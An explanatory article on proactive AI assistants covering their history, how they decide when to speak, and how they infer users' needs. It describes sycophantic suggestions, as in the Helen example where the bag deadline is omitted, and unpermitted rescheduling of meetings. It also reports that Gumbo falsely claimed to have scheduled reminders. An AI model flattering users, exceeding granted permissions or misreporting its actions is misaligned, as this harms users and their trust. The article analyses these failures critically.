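# Irrelevant, sycophantic and intrusive suggestions from proactive AI assistants

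## What a proactive assistant does and how its suggestions fail

A proactive assistant is software that offers or gives help without being asked. A reactive assistant waits for a request, as chatbots such as ChatGPT did at first. Proactive assistants are older than these chatbots. Microsoft put one into its Office programs in 1997, and during 2025 and 2026 OpenAI, Google and Meta all launched consumer products that can message the user first. An intervention is any unrequested act by a proactive assistant that reaches the user or changes something, from a one-line reminder to a finished task.

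Proactive assistants are meant to reduce the effort of asking for help. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a paper about an assistant for programmers, divides that effort into two parts. The user has to supply the context, for instance by copying a code file into the chat window, and then describe the task in words. An assistant that can already see the workspace might spare the user both. People also fail to ask for things they don't know exist. One student had been discussing with ChatGPT how to arrange days off during a grant period in Taiwan. The next morning, Pulse, an OpenAI feature that prepared suggestions overnight, suggested planning the breaks around the dates when train tickets go on sale, which the student would never have thought to look up. The example comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), so it illustrates a good suggestion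 but not how often Pulse produced one.

Requests have a large advantage because a person who asks for help reveals that they want it, what they want it with, and that the moment is convenient. An assistant that acts without a request has to guess all of this from indirect signs.

### The steps behind a suggestion

A proactive assistant generally observes the user's situation, infers a need, decides whether to make a suggestion, chooses its content and form, and then notes the user's response.

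What an assistant can observe depends on what the user has connected to it. Chen and colleagues' assistant read the code in the editor, the programmer's earlier messages and, in some cases, the output of the terminal, where programs print their results and errors. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse*, Pulse drew on past chats, users' ratings of earlier suggestions, news, and Gmail and Google Calendar if the user had switched those on. It also drew on memory, the facts about a user that an assistant stores and uses in later conversations.

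The assistant has to infer what the user needs from these observations. If a calendar entry reads "Lisbon", the assistant can infer a trip, but it still has to guess whether the traveller would like a restaurant suggestion, a reminder to pack an adapter, or nothing at all. In recent systems, a large language model makes this guess. Chen and colleagues gave the model a programmer's current context and had it write a set of candidate suggestions, such as a bug fix or a new feature.

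The assistant must next decide whether to speak. It can raise a false alarm by intervening when the user has no need for it, or leave a missed need by staying silent when the user would have benefited from help. How readily it should speak depends on how much harm each error does. It can also choose between offering help, which means proposing it and waiting for consent, and providing the help at once. Horvitz (1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft research prototype that ran on top of the Outlook mail program and helped with scheduling. In University of Wisconsin lecture slides, Mutlu summarises how LookOut handled a possible meeting request in an email. At high confidence it opened the calendar with the event already filled in, at medium confidence it asked whether to schedule the meeting, and at low confidence it did nothing.

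The form of a suggestion matters because the same advice can take two seconds or two minutes to deal with. Chen and colleagues' assistant showed a single sentence that named the type of suggestion and described it briefly. The programmer could open it for details, preview the change in the code, or dismiss it. Google Research's *Sensible Agent* (2025) addresses the same problem for augmented-reality glasses, which overlay digital information on what the wearer sees. Its interactions are designed to draw little attention, since talking aloud to one's glasses can be awkward in company.

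Finally, the user accepts, dismisses, rates or ignores the suggestion, and the assistant can record which. The engagement rate is the share of interventions that users open or take up. Chen and colleagues argue that these reactions should influence both the content and the timing of later suggestions. Some software seems not to use this feedback. In *Every app on my phone has decided I need AI*, Vargas (2026) complains about apps that keep offering AI features to people who repeatedly dismiss them. Missed needs are even harder to learn from, because the assistant made no suggestion for the user to react to.

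### A trip in the calendar

Makers of proactive assistants often use travel as an example in their publicity. OpenAI suggested that Pulse, once it had access to a user's calendar, might recommend restaurants for an upcoming trip. A promotional screenshot reproduced by the technology newsletter Platformer shows Pulse offering a user a guide to Heathrow and dinner ideas shortly before a trip.

Suppose Helen's calendar shows a flight to Lisbon at 18:10 on Friday, and her assistant can read her calendar, email and earlier chats. A good suggestion would be a message on Wednesday evening telling her that engineering works will close the railway line to the airport on Friday afternoon, and giving the time of a coach.

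Now suppose that the assistant sends Helen a list of Lisbon hotels instead. She mentioned in a chat last month that she is staying with her brother, so she doesn't need a hotel. The list matches the topic of her week, but a relevant suggestion must also address something the user needs in the present situation. This suggestion is therefore irrelevant, and the intervention is a false alarm. OpenAI warned of a similar fault when it launched Pulse, saying that Pulse might give tips for a project the user had already completed.

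A sycophantic suggestion agrees with, flatters or defers to the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, a behaviour that researchers have documented in many language models. Suppose Helen has told the assistant that she hates waiting in airports and plans to leave the office at five on Friday. The drive takes fifty minutes on a Friday, so she would arrive at 17:50, 25 minutes after the airline stops accepting bags. On Friday morning the assistant writes, unasked, that leaving at five is sensible and will spare her the queues, and it recommends a podcast for the drive. Sycophancy usually affects how a reactive assistant answers questions, but a proactive assistant also chooses which subjects to raise, so it can be sycophantic by mentioning the podcast and leaving out the bag deadline.

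On Thursday at eleven, while Helen is presenting to clients with her screen on the wall, a banner reminds her to collect a prescription before she flies. The assistant found the pharmacy's message in her email. The reminder is correct, and she would otherwise have forgotten, but it is intrusive because it interrupts her presentation and reveals something about her health to the clients. Intrusiveness is the burden an intervention imposes by interrupting users, taking control from them or using their personal information in unwelcome ways, whatever its content. The assistant could take control from Helen without interrupting her, by moving her Friday afternoon meeting to Monday and notifying five colleagues. That would also be over-proactivity, which means intervening too early or going further than the evidence or the user's permission supports. Helen let the assistant read her calendar but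 never told it to reschedule meetings.

The last failure is staying silent when the user needs a suggestion. On Tuesday the airline emails Helen that her flight now leaves at 15:40. The assistant can read both the email and her calendar entry, which shows a different time, but it doesn't tell her. It doesn't interrupt her all week, and on Friday she misses her plane. An assistant that makes no suggestions won't annoy anyone with them, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how well it works.

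These failures are separate, and fixing one can leave the others in place. The prescription reminder was relevant but intrusive. The same words would have been welcome on Helen's phone after she left the meeting room. Better timing would not fix the advice about leaving at five, which is bad at any hour. Helen might well have given that advice a thumbs up, since it pleased her and she had not yet seen the consequences. The hotel list was irrelevant, but it was not flattering, and as one card in a morning digest it would hardly have interrupted her. Sometimes fixing one failure makes another more likely. An assistant that searches more of Helen's old chats and email will find the information about the brother, but it will also have more private material to display at the wrong moment.

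The advice to leave at five doesn't serve Helen, but it is relevant because it concerns catching the flight, which is what she needs help with. If the assistant had given the same advice because stale traffic data put the drive at fifteen minutes, it would have been an ordinary mistake rather than sycophancy. One can distinguish the two by changing Helen's stated preference and keeping the facts the same. If she had said that she likes to arrive early, and the assistant had then recommended leaving at half past three, her wishes were influencing its account of the facts.

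### From Clippy to assistants that write first

Microsoft researchers began the Lumiere project in 1993 to estimate, from a person's clicks and keystrokes, the probability that the person was pursuing a given goal and would welcome help with it. Horvitz recounts in *Lumiere Project* that the team ran "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a hidden human plays the part of the machine, and built distinctions from those studies into its statistical models. Lumiere prototypes became the basis for components of the Office Assistant in Office 97, according to Microsoft Research's *The Lumiere Project*.

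The Office Assistant's default character in English was a cartoon paperclip known as Clippy. When someone typed an address followed by "Dear", Clippy appeared with a message that they seemed to be writing a letter and an offer to help. The offer may well have been relevant to someone writing their first letter in Word, but a secretary on the tenth letter of the day didn't need it. Many users found Clippy intrusive, and critics objected that it interrupted people with advice that didn't suit what they were doing.

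Microsoft (2001) announced that Office XP would ship with Clippy turned off, saying the new software was so easy to use that Clippy had become unnecessary. That was a marketing claim and hardly explains what went wrong. According to Chen and colleagues, many early proactive assistants were poorly received because they were less capable than users expected, and many of them relied on pre-set messages or simple models.

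Inline code completion did much better. GitHub Copilot, the best-known example, proposes code at the programmer's cursor. Chen and colleagues report that programmers received it well and that randomised studies found gains in productivity. This is probably partly because a programmer who doesn't want a completion can simply keep typing. But a completion tool is limited to working from the cursor's position. An assistant in a chat panel could point out a bug two hundred lines earlier, though it would then have to judge whether the programmer wants to hear about it now. OpenAI has since extended completion to the user's own messages. According to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), its coding tool Codex began suggesting the user's next message in October 2026. The user accepts the suggestion with the Tab key and can edit it before sending.

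OpenAI released Pulse to Pro subscribers on 25 September 2025, adding unrequested suggestions to an ordinary chatbot. Pulse did research overnight and presented the results in the morning as cards that the user could skim, open or rate. If the user connected a calendar, it might also draft a meeting agenda or remind them to buy a birthday present. OpenAI later announced that it was retiring Pulse in favour of scheduled tasks, which let a user ask once for a briefing and receive it every morning. It explained that proactive features had proved most useful when they were personalised, focused on action and steerable by the user. A scheduled briefing is partly reactive and partly proactive, because the user requests it but the assistant still has to guess what to include.

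OpenAI continued to work on assistants that send unscheduled messages. On 29 September 2026 it introduced "dots", agents that pursue a user's goals between conversations, within limits the user sets. A month later it began letting dots send text messages, starting with Pro users in the United States. OpenAI says a dot will proactively text its user updates that may be relevant.

Google uses the word "proactive" more loosely. It says Gemini Spark, an agent that runs on Google's servers around the clock, manages tasks proactively. But the examples in Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) are jobs that the user sets up first, such as checking each month's credit card statement for new or hidden subscription fees. Spark does this work unattended, but the user asked for it in advance. Daily Brief, which Google announced alongside Spark, fits the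 definition of a proactive assistant better. Once a user opts in, it collects urgent email and upcoming events into a morning digest and chooses next steps to suggest.

Meta's Muse, launched in September 2026, has the broadest scope of these products. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises that it will make suggestions without being prompted and act on details that a person mentioned only once. Muse can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, or suggest a dinner party menu that accounts for friends' dietary restrictions and then send the invitations.

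Meta's and Google's agents ask the user before they send an email or spend money. These checks guard against over-proactivity where it would do the most damage, but they do little about bad suggestions, because an agent needs no approval to propose a menu, praise a plan or buzz a phone. To correct bad suggestions, users can leave ratings in Daily Brief or tell Muse to forget something, but both depend on the user noticing that something was wrong.

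*Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026), a commentary by an investor who has been testing several of these assistants, argues that unrequested messages will make the products succeed, because many people face an empty chat box with no idea what to ask for. Siegler also expects users to turn off an assistant that writes too often, or whose suggestions seem "creepy" because of what they show it knows about the user. He thinks Muse and dots have so far kept the balance, though this is one enthusiast's early impression. The launch announcements for Pulse, Daily Brief, Spark and Muse give no figures for how many suggestions users dismiss.

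## How an assistant should decide whether to speak

Researchers often treat the decision to speak as a problem of expected utility. For each possible action, the assistant multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then chooses the action with the highest total.

### Weighing false alarms against missed needs

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz applied this method to LookOut, the scheduling prototype for Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to see their calendar. There were four possible outcomes, because the user either wanted the calendar or didn't, and LookOut either opened it or did nothing. Horvitz gave each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user.

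Two differences between these utilities settle the choice. If the user has a need, the benefit B is how much better off they are with the suggestion than without it. If they have no need, the cost C is how much worse off a false alarm leaves them than silence would. Let p be the probability of a need. Speaking then gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile when

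p × B > (1 − p) × C

Expanding the right-hand side and collecting the terms in p gives p × (C + B) > C. The assistant should therefore speak when

p > C / (C + B)

Suppose that meeting a real need is worth 3 units and a false alarm does 1 unit of harm. The threshold is then 1/4, so the assistant should speak whenever the chance of a need is above 25%, even if it is probably wrong. If the user is deep in concentration and a false alarm does 9 units of harm, the threshold rises to 9/12, or 75%. An assistant that is 60% sure of a need should speak in the first case but not in the second. The choice of units doesn't matter, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm of a false alarm (C) to the benefit of meeting a need (B).

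Horvitz gives other reasons the threshold can change. On a large screen, an unwanted calendar covers less of the user's work, which lowers C. When the user is in a hurry, going without help is worse, which raises B.

*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026), a paper on programming assistants, restates Horvitz's principles slightly differently. It subtracts a penalty for interrupting from the expected value of the outcome, even when the suggestion is useful. If help is worth 4 and the penalty is 1, the threshold is again 0.25. But if the penalty is 9, even a suggestion certain to help isn't worth making. The 0.75 in the earlier example assumes that the user's concentration makes only unwanted suggestions more harmful. A welcome suggestion probably breaks concentration too, so 0.75 may be too low.

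LookOut could also ask whether the user wanted help. Asking usually bothers a user who doesn't want the calendar less than opening it would, but it delays one who does. Suppose that, compared with silence, opening the calendar is worth 3 to a user who wants it and −9 to one who doesn't, while asking is worth 2 and −1. If p is the probability that the user wants the calendar, asking is better than silence when p is above 1/3, and opening the calendar is better than asking when p is above 8/9. LookOut used two thresholds of this kind to separate low, medium and high confidence. Asking is rarely harmless, however, as the reaction to Clippy's offers showed.

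### When needs are rare

The rule needs an accurate estimate of p, which depends heavily on how often needs arise. Suppose an assistant checks on its user at 100 moments, and the user has a need at 5 of them. Its detector recognises 90% of the needs (its sensitivity) and stays quiet at 90% of the moments without one (its specificity). On average, it will recognise 4.5 of the 5 needs and raise false alarms at 9.5 of the other 95 moments. Only 4.5 of its 14 interventions, or about 32%, will be useful.

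| Sensitivity | Specificity | Useful interventions | False alarms | Share useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% |
| 100% | 90% | 5 | 9.5 | 34% |
| 90% | 99% | 4.5 | 0.95 | 83% |

Perfect sensitivity would hardly help, because few needs are left to find. Raising specificity to 99% removes nine-tenths of the false alarms and makes about 83% of suggestions useful.

These shares are also the probabilities to compare with the threshold. When the original detector signals a need, the need is real 32% of the time. That is high enough to interrupt the relaxed user, whose threshold is 25%, but far too low for the concentrating user, whose threshold is 75%. With 99% specificity, a signal would justify interrupting either user.

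Accuracy is misleading here. The original detector makes the right decision at 90 of the 100 moments, but an assistant that never spoke would be right at 95. In their survey of the field, *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore want researchers to report first how often users need help, and to count false interventions per hour. If the assistant in the example checked once a minute, it would raise nearly six false alarms an hour.

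How rare needs are in practice depends on what counts as a need. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProAgentBench*, recorded more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students. They divided the recordings into 28,528 events, about 25% of which involved a language model, and treated turning to a language model as a sign that the person needed help. If needs were that common, the detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be right in 75% of its interventions. But someone who opens a chatbot may not have wanted an uninvited suggestion, and the logs don't show needs that the participants never noticed.

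Horvitz's team first trained LookOut on about 1,000 emails, half relevant to the calendar and half not. A detector trained on such an even mix will overestimate p in an inbox where few emails concern meetings, unless someone corrects its estimates for the difference.

### What a fixed threshold misses

The calculation so far treats each suggestion separately, but a false alarm also affects how people react to later suggestions. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) model this effect as a change in the chance that a user heeds advice. When advice is redundant because the user would have decided correctly anyway, that chance falls by 30% of its current value. Three redundant suggestions in a row reduce it from 100% to 70%, 49% and 34%. If the next suggestion prevents a mistake, the chance rises only to 54%.

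This raises the threshold even if each interruption is no more annoying than the last. If the user heeds only 34% of suggestions, a benefit of 3 shrinks to about 1 on average. With C still at 1, the threshold goes from 0.25 to about 0.49.

In this model the first false alarm does the most damage, since each one removes a share of what is left. If users have limited patience, the damage could instead grow with each false alarm. Suppose Helen, the traveller from the earlier example, would turn off her assistant after the fifth pointless message in a week. The first message wastes a few seconds of her time, but the fifth makes her lose all the help she would have received afterwards, perhaps including a warning that her flight has moved. An assistant that doesn't know her limit should become more cautious as the false alarms add up.

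Steyvers and Mayer simulated a user who was always right on familiar tasks and right 30% of the time on unfamiliar ones. A policy that planned ahead and withheld advice during familiar tasks led to 86.6% correct decisions, compared with 83.6% for constant advice and 65.1% for no advice. The modest advantage over constant advice disappeared when the simulated user also got a fifth of the familiar tasks wrong. The simulation assumes that the advice is always correct, and no real users took part.

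Some evidence suggests that people's trust in an assistant is easier to lose than to regain. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026), 30 people read logs of an assistant's work over a simulated week. In one log, the user had told the assistant to ask before adding anything to the calendar, but on the fourth day it added a study session without asking. After lapses like this, readers' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale. It rose by only 1.27 points when the assistant respected the user's wishes again. False alarms might plausibly have a similar effect, but these lapses were over-proactive actions rather than false alarms, and the participants read about an assistant instead of living with one.

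A fixed threshold also doesn't account for the option of speaking later. Suppose Helen's assistant is 95% sure that she still needs a reminder about her prescription. A needed reminder would give her a benefit of 3. An unneeded one would do a harm of 9 while she is presenting to clients, but only 1 half an hour later. Since 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.75, an assistant following the rule would speak at once, for an expected gain of 2.4. Waiting half an hour would raise the expected gain to 2.8. Speaking now would be better only if the delay mattered, for instance because the pharmacy was about to close.

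LookOut made some allowance for this. Horvitz's team recorded how long people read an email before opening the calendar, and had LookOut wait longer for longer emails. A more recent study by Oh and colleagues suggests how much timing can matter. Participants accepted only 26.7% of correct help that competed with work in progress, but 97.8% of help that the assistant prepared overnight, even though the overnight help needed correcting in the morning.

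Finally, a threshold on the probability of a need does not reflect how good the suggestion is. An assistant may be 90% sure that Helen needs a way to the airport but have only last year's timetable to offer. The survey by Tang and colleagues therefore recommends estimating how much a particular intervention would improve on silence, not only whether a need exists.

### PRISM

*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extends Horvitz's rule with a separate estimate of whether the user will accept the suggestion, and with longer reasoning when the decision is close.

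PRISM begins with a quick pass in which a language model reads the user's recent activity and estimates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that they would accept an offer of it. These can differ a great deal. A programmer stuck on a bug may still want to solve it alone, and someone who needs no help may accept a harmless suggestion.

PRISM then compares the probability of acceptance with a threshold. Let n be the probability of a need, C the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed need. PRISM speaks if the probability of acceptance is at least

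C / (C + n × M)

This has the same form as Horvitz's threshold, except that staying silent counts as less harmful when a need is unlikely. If missing a need is twice as bad as a false alarm, PRISM requires a 36% chance of acceptance when the estimated probability of a need is 90%, and an 83% chance when it is 10%.

If the quick estimate of acceptance is within 0.1 of the threshold, PRISM makes a second, slower pass with more reasoning before it decides. This makes sense because extra reasoning is most likely to change close decisions. With a threshold of 0.36, an estimate of 0.40 would trigger the slow pass, while an estimate of 0.80 would lead PRISM to speak at once. About 11% of cases needed the slow pass. PRISM's 95th-percentile response time was 196 milliseconds, compared with 176 for quick passes alone and 312 for slow passes every time.

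Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on 233 clips that they had kept out of training. The clips came from ProactiveBench, a collection of recorded user activity from coding, writing and daily life. In the main results, judges considered 22.9% of PRISM's interventions unwanted, compared with 50.2% for an earlier model trained for the same benchmark. PRISM also detected 98.9% of the cases where users needed help.

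The judges were three language models voting by majority. On a sample of 229 events, they agreed with the majority view of seven volunteers 89% of the time. The vote was not fully independent, because one of the three was DeepSeek-R1, whose decisions PRISM had been trained to imitate. When humans judged instead, PRISM's false-alarm rate was 25.9%, still below DeepSeek-R1's 29.7%.

These results are weaker evidence of restraint than they look. Before training, the language model inside PRISM already had a false-alarm rate of 26.7%, so training lowered it by only about four points. The share of needs it found, which had been 74%, improved most. If the published recall, precision and accuracy have their usual definitions, they imply that PRISM intervened in about 99% of cases and the earlier benchmark model in about 98%. PRISM's lower false-alarm rate must then come almost entirely from making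 suggestions that the judges liked better, rather than from staying silent.

The derivation in an appendix to *PRISM* contains an inverted fraction, which makes the threshold for speaking rise with the probability that the user needs help. The assistant would then be more reluctant to speak when the user was more likely to need it. According to the appendix, the code uses this version by default, so it is unclear which rule produced the results.

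When Fu and colleagues removed PRISM's estimate of need, the false-alarm rate rose to 62.5%. They also compared PRISM's adaptive threshold with a fixed threshold of 0.5, using an untrained model whose estimates were not calibrated. A calibrated model's probabilities match actual frequencies, so about 70% of the moments to which it assigns a 70% probability of need do involve one. With the uncalibrated estimates, the fixed threshold missed fewer needs and had a lower false-alarm rate (28.2% against 31.7%). A threshold that weighs false alarms against missed needs can therefore do worse than a fixed one if the probabilities it uses are wrong.

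### Coverage and risk curves

Each threshold gives one mix of useful suggestions and false alarms. To compare the possible mixes, researchers vary the threshold and plot coverage against risk. Coverage is the share of opportunities at which the assistant speaks. Risk is the average loss per intervention, which in the simplest case is the share of interventions that are false alarms. A strict threshold allows only the suggestions the assistant is most confident in, so coverage and risk are usually both low, and relaxing the threshold raises both.

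Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, studied this trade-off for GitHub Copilot, using logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft who accepted about 22% of its code suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict acceptance, then calculated what would have happened if Copilot had hidden the suggestions that programmers were least likely to accept. A light filter would have hidden about 25% of the suggestions, 94.7% of which programmers had rejected. A heavier filter would have hidden about 53%, of which they had rejected 91.3%. The following table shows the consequences.

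| Filter | Coverage | Risk (share of shown suggestions rejected) | Accepted suggestions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| Light | 75% | 72% | 94% |
| Heavy | 47% | 62% | 80% |

The last column is necessary because risk, like the number of complaints, takes no account of missed needs.

The curve depends on the quality of the predictions, but the best point on it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For every 100 suggestions, switching from the light filter to the heavy one would spare programmers about 24 they would have rejected and lose about 3 they would have accepted. The switch is worthwhile if losing a useful suggestion is less than about seven times as bad as reading a useless one. The calculation uses past behaviour, and programmers might have treated the remaining suggestions differently if they had seen fewer.

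PRISM's settings produce a similar trade-off. When Fu and colleagues raised the penalty for a false alarm from 0.25 to 1.2 times the penalty for a missed need, the false-alarm rate fell from 29.6% to 23.2%, but the share of needs found also fell, from 100% to 89.6%.

They also summarise the balance of benefit and burden as the area under a curve, to compare systems without choosing a threshold. One weakness is that their appendix calculates the benefit from the model's own estimates of acceptance, so an overconfident model would get a higher score.

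### Finding out what an interruption costs

All of these methods require numbers for costs and benefits, which researchers rarely measure. Fu and colleagues tried a range of cost ratios. *Time and Space* (2026), a design for personal assistants, shows a reminder shortly before a deadline if the task is unfinished and the value of acting exceeds the cost of interrupting, but the developer has to supply both numbers.

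Mozannar and colleagues tried to express the benefits and drawbacks of a suggestion in programmers' time. Showing a suggestion takes the time spent checking it and any time spent waiting for it. Accepting it saves the difference between the time needed to write the code by hand and the time needed to edit the suggested code. If checking takes 5 seconds, writing takes 40 and editing takes 15, with no waiting, accepting the suggestion saves 25 seconds, so it is worth showing when the probability of acceptance is above 5/25, or 0.2.

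These times were very hard to predict. The best model of checking time explained only 13% of the variation between suggestions, not much better than guessing the median every time. One likely reason is that logs don't record what a programmer is doing during a pause. In a smaller study, 21 programmers looked back over their sessions and labelled what they had been doing, such as thinking or checking a suggestion. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 62% to 84%. But an assistant can't collect such labels while people work, because asking them what they are thinking every few seconds would interrupt them.

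Mozannar and colleagues therefore used only the probability that a programmer would accept a suggestion. This is easier to estimate than time saved, but it is an imperfect substitute because a rejected suggestion can still give the programmer a useful idea. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* proposes estimating how disruptive an interruption would be from indirect signs such as typing speed, idle time, calendar entries and recently dismissed suggestions. These signs can show that someone is probably busy, but turning "busy" into a number that can be compared with the value of a suggestion requires a further assumption.

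Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured the burden of questions that assistants ask while carrying out a task. In their system, a clear and worthwhile question takes about 1 unit of attention, and a confusing question that the assistant could have answered itself takes up to 3. To test this measure, they had two annotators compare pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When the annotators found one conversation more tiring than the other, their choice matched the measure 75% of the time. They were reading transcripts of conversations with simulated users, so they were judging someone else's burden. The users had also requested the task, and a question about a task in progress is probably more welcome than an unprompted suggestion.

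Even a good measure of attention doesn't show how much a particular person values theirs. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by calculating a break-even point. In their customer-service tests, a limit of three questions per task reduced the demand on users' attention by 36% and kept 80% of the improvement in task scores that came from asking. The questions beyond that limit added about two points, on a 100-point scale, for each unit of attention they used. The limit therefore benefits only people who would give up more than about two points to save a unit of attention.

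By the same approach, the detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity delivers 4.5 useful interventions for every 9.5 false alarms, so it is worth having for anyone who considers the harm of a false alarm less than about half the benefit of a useful suggestion. A developer can calculate this threshold without knowing how users weigh the two, but still has to find out which users meet it. People do seem to differ. When Oh and colleagues offered participants help that would take ten minutes to review and would not delay any other work, about 64% preferred to have it prepared overnight and the rest did not.

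Long-term effects are even less certain. The survey by Tang and colleagues examined 13 representative studies and data sets, none of which followed individual users over a long period to find out whether proactive help left them better off. Estimating a person's preferences from the suggestions they accept and dismiss is a separate problem.

LookOut let its users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Few people could assign a utility to an interruption, but users may find it easier to say how many pointless messages they would tolerate for each useful one. Someone who would tolerate two has chosen a probability threshold of one third.

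## How a need is inferred and why suggestions turn out irrelevant

A user's needs are rarely explicit in traces of activity such as screenshots, emails and camera images, so an assistant has to use these traces to estimate how likely a need is.

In the 1990s, engineers had to decide in advance what each trace of a user's activity could mean. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), a paper that dates from 1998, describes a language developed to translate events inside a program into variables in a statistical model of the user's goals. Such a model can recognise only the goals that someone has built into it. With a large language model, a developer can convert the activity into text and ask what the user might need. The model may then suggest things no engineer anticipated, but it can also describe a plausible need that doesn't exist.

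*Proactive Agent* (2024) describes an early system of this sort. Its developers collected records of real activity, had a language model generate similar synthetic events, and used these to train a model to propose tasks. Tang and colleagues found that training on the real recordings in ProAgentBench gave considerably better results than training on synthetic data. Real interactions came in bursts, a pattern missing from the synthetic data. Predictions also improved when the model was given the user's earlier activity.

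### General User Models

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most thoroughly documented systems. A General User Model is a growing list of plain-language statements about one person, called propositions. Each proposition has a confidence score. An assistant called Gumbo uses the list to make suggestions.

When the user types or clicks, the software takes a screenshot. A vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, transcribes what has changed and describes what the user did. A privacy filter is then meant to block anything the user would not expect the system to record, such as a banking password. The filter lets some things through. In a test with email, participants objected to 7 of 180 propositions on privacy grounds.

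A second language model reads the transcript, writes out its reasoning, and turns it into propositions. It rates its confidence in each proposition from 1 to 10, and the system rescales the ratings to between 0 and 1. If a friend's wedding invitation appears on the screen, the proposition that the user is invited to a wedding gets a confidence of 1.0. The proposition that the user needs to buy or rent a suit gets only 0.4, because nothing on the screen mentions a suit.

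The system then searches for older propositions on the same subject and revises them. In one example, it had recorded that the user sometimes looked at ice cream recipes while writing. It then recorded that the user had messaged ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. Each proposition had a confidence of 6 out of 10. The language model merged them into the claim that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, and gave that claim a confidence of 10. The merged claim goes further than either observation, so it may not deserve more confidence.

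Propositions also go out of date, so the system multiplies the relevance of each one by exp(−2 × d × age in days), where d is a decay score that the language model chooses. Shaikh and colleagues give a score of 1.0 to the fact that someone is a PhD student and 0.6 to the fact that they are debugging a memory leak. With these scores, the formula would leave the first fact with 14% of its weight after a day and the second with 30%, although the first should stay relevant for longer. The working system presumably reverses either the scores or the formula. An assistant that discounted lasting facts faster than temporary ones would keep offering help with yesterday's bug.

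Whenever a new proposition appears, Gumbo gathers related ones and prompts the language model for five suggestions. Suppose it has inferred that the user is going to a wedding in Chicago (with probability 0.8), owns no suitable formal clothes (0.6) and is short of money (0.5). It might suggest looking for cheap suit rentals in Chicago. If the three propositions were independent, the chance that all were true would be 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24%. They are probably not independent, and a wealthier guest might still want to rent a suit. Even so, a suggestion that combines several reasonable guesses can easily be wrong.

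Gumbo uses Horvitz's method of comparing expected utilities to decide whether to show a suggestion. The language model estimates the probability that the user will value the suggestion, the benefit of showing it, and the harm from a false alarm and from a missed need. Too many suggestions still passed this test, so Shaikh and colleagues limited Gumbo to one a minute.

### Accurate statements and useful suggestions

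Shaikh and colleagues first tested the propositions on email. Eighteen people each fed their last 200 emails into the system and judged a sample of the resulting propositions. They rated 76% of these as correct, including all of those with the highest confidence.

Shaikh and colleagues checked calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if false). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The system scored 0.17, and they consider it well calibrated. But stating a confidence of 76% every time would have scored 0.18, so the individual confidence scores added little on average.

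Five people let the system watch their screens for five days and judged 79% of the sampled propositions correct, but the system's confidence ratings had a Brier score of 0.28, slightly worse than assigning every proposition a 50% probability. The system was mostly underconfident, which Shaikh and colleagues prefer to overconfidence because a wrong assumption about a user can damage trust. However, an underconfident assistant will miss needs if it makes suggestions only above some confidence threshold.

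Accuracy alone is also a weak measure of a system's propositions, because a proposition can be true but obvious. In the email study, a stripped-down version that read each email in isolation was 74% accurate, not significantly worse than the full system, but participants preferred the full system's propositions when they compared the two.

The five people who shared their screens also tried Gumbo's suggestions for four days, after a day of observation only. They rated 25% of the suggestions 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. For one participant who was about to move across the country, Gumbo used conversations with a roommate, only half in English, to plan a schedule that worked backwards from the move-in date and stayed within the budget. About 21% of suggestions were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. For example, it told one participant that it had scheduled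 reminders, although it had no way to do so.

Five participants is a very small sample, and all were acquaintances of the researchers or friends of those acquaintances. Still, the gap between 79% correct propositions and 25% strong suggestions makes sense. One participant's model correctly recorded where they worked, but knowing someone's employer is of little use in working out what would help them on a given afternoon.

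### Passing glances and finished tasks

Irrelevant suggestions have several causes, and each needs a different fix. An assistant can mistake an incidental cue for an interest. One participant in the email study found that the system had treated the content of a phishing email as the participant's own interest, with fairly high confidence. Other models gave too much weight to a single hobby or a recent purchase.

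A plan mentioned in a group chat may belong to someone other than the user. *ProEvent* (2026) tests whether language models can track a user's upcoming events from synthetic chats. Changing speakers, overlapping conversations and irrelevant messages made this substantially harder.

Cameras pick up even more incidental material. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for augmented-reality glasses. It uses GPS to find nearby shops and stations, motion sensors to tell whether the wearer is moving, and a microphone to transcribe conversation. The camera takes a picture every five seconds when the wearer is moving or near a relevant place, and every minute otherwise. A vision-language model receives all this along with notes on the wearer's preferences, such as being careful about prices. It describes the scene, decides whether the wearer has a need, and can look up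 information such as a bus timetable. It is instructed to stay silent if the need is unclear.

Someone walking through a shop sees hundreds of products without wanting to know about any of them. ProAgent therefore compares consecutive frames from the wearer's camera before it sends a message. If the same details stay in view, the wearer is probably looking at something rather than just passing it. ProAgent also drops messages that closely resemble recent ones. When Yang and colleagues removed both checks, the number of reminders nearly doubled, while a combined measure of false alarms and missed needs hardly changed.

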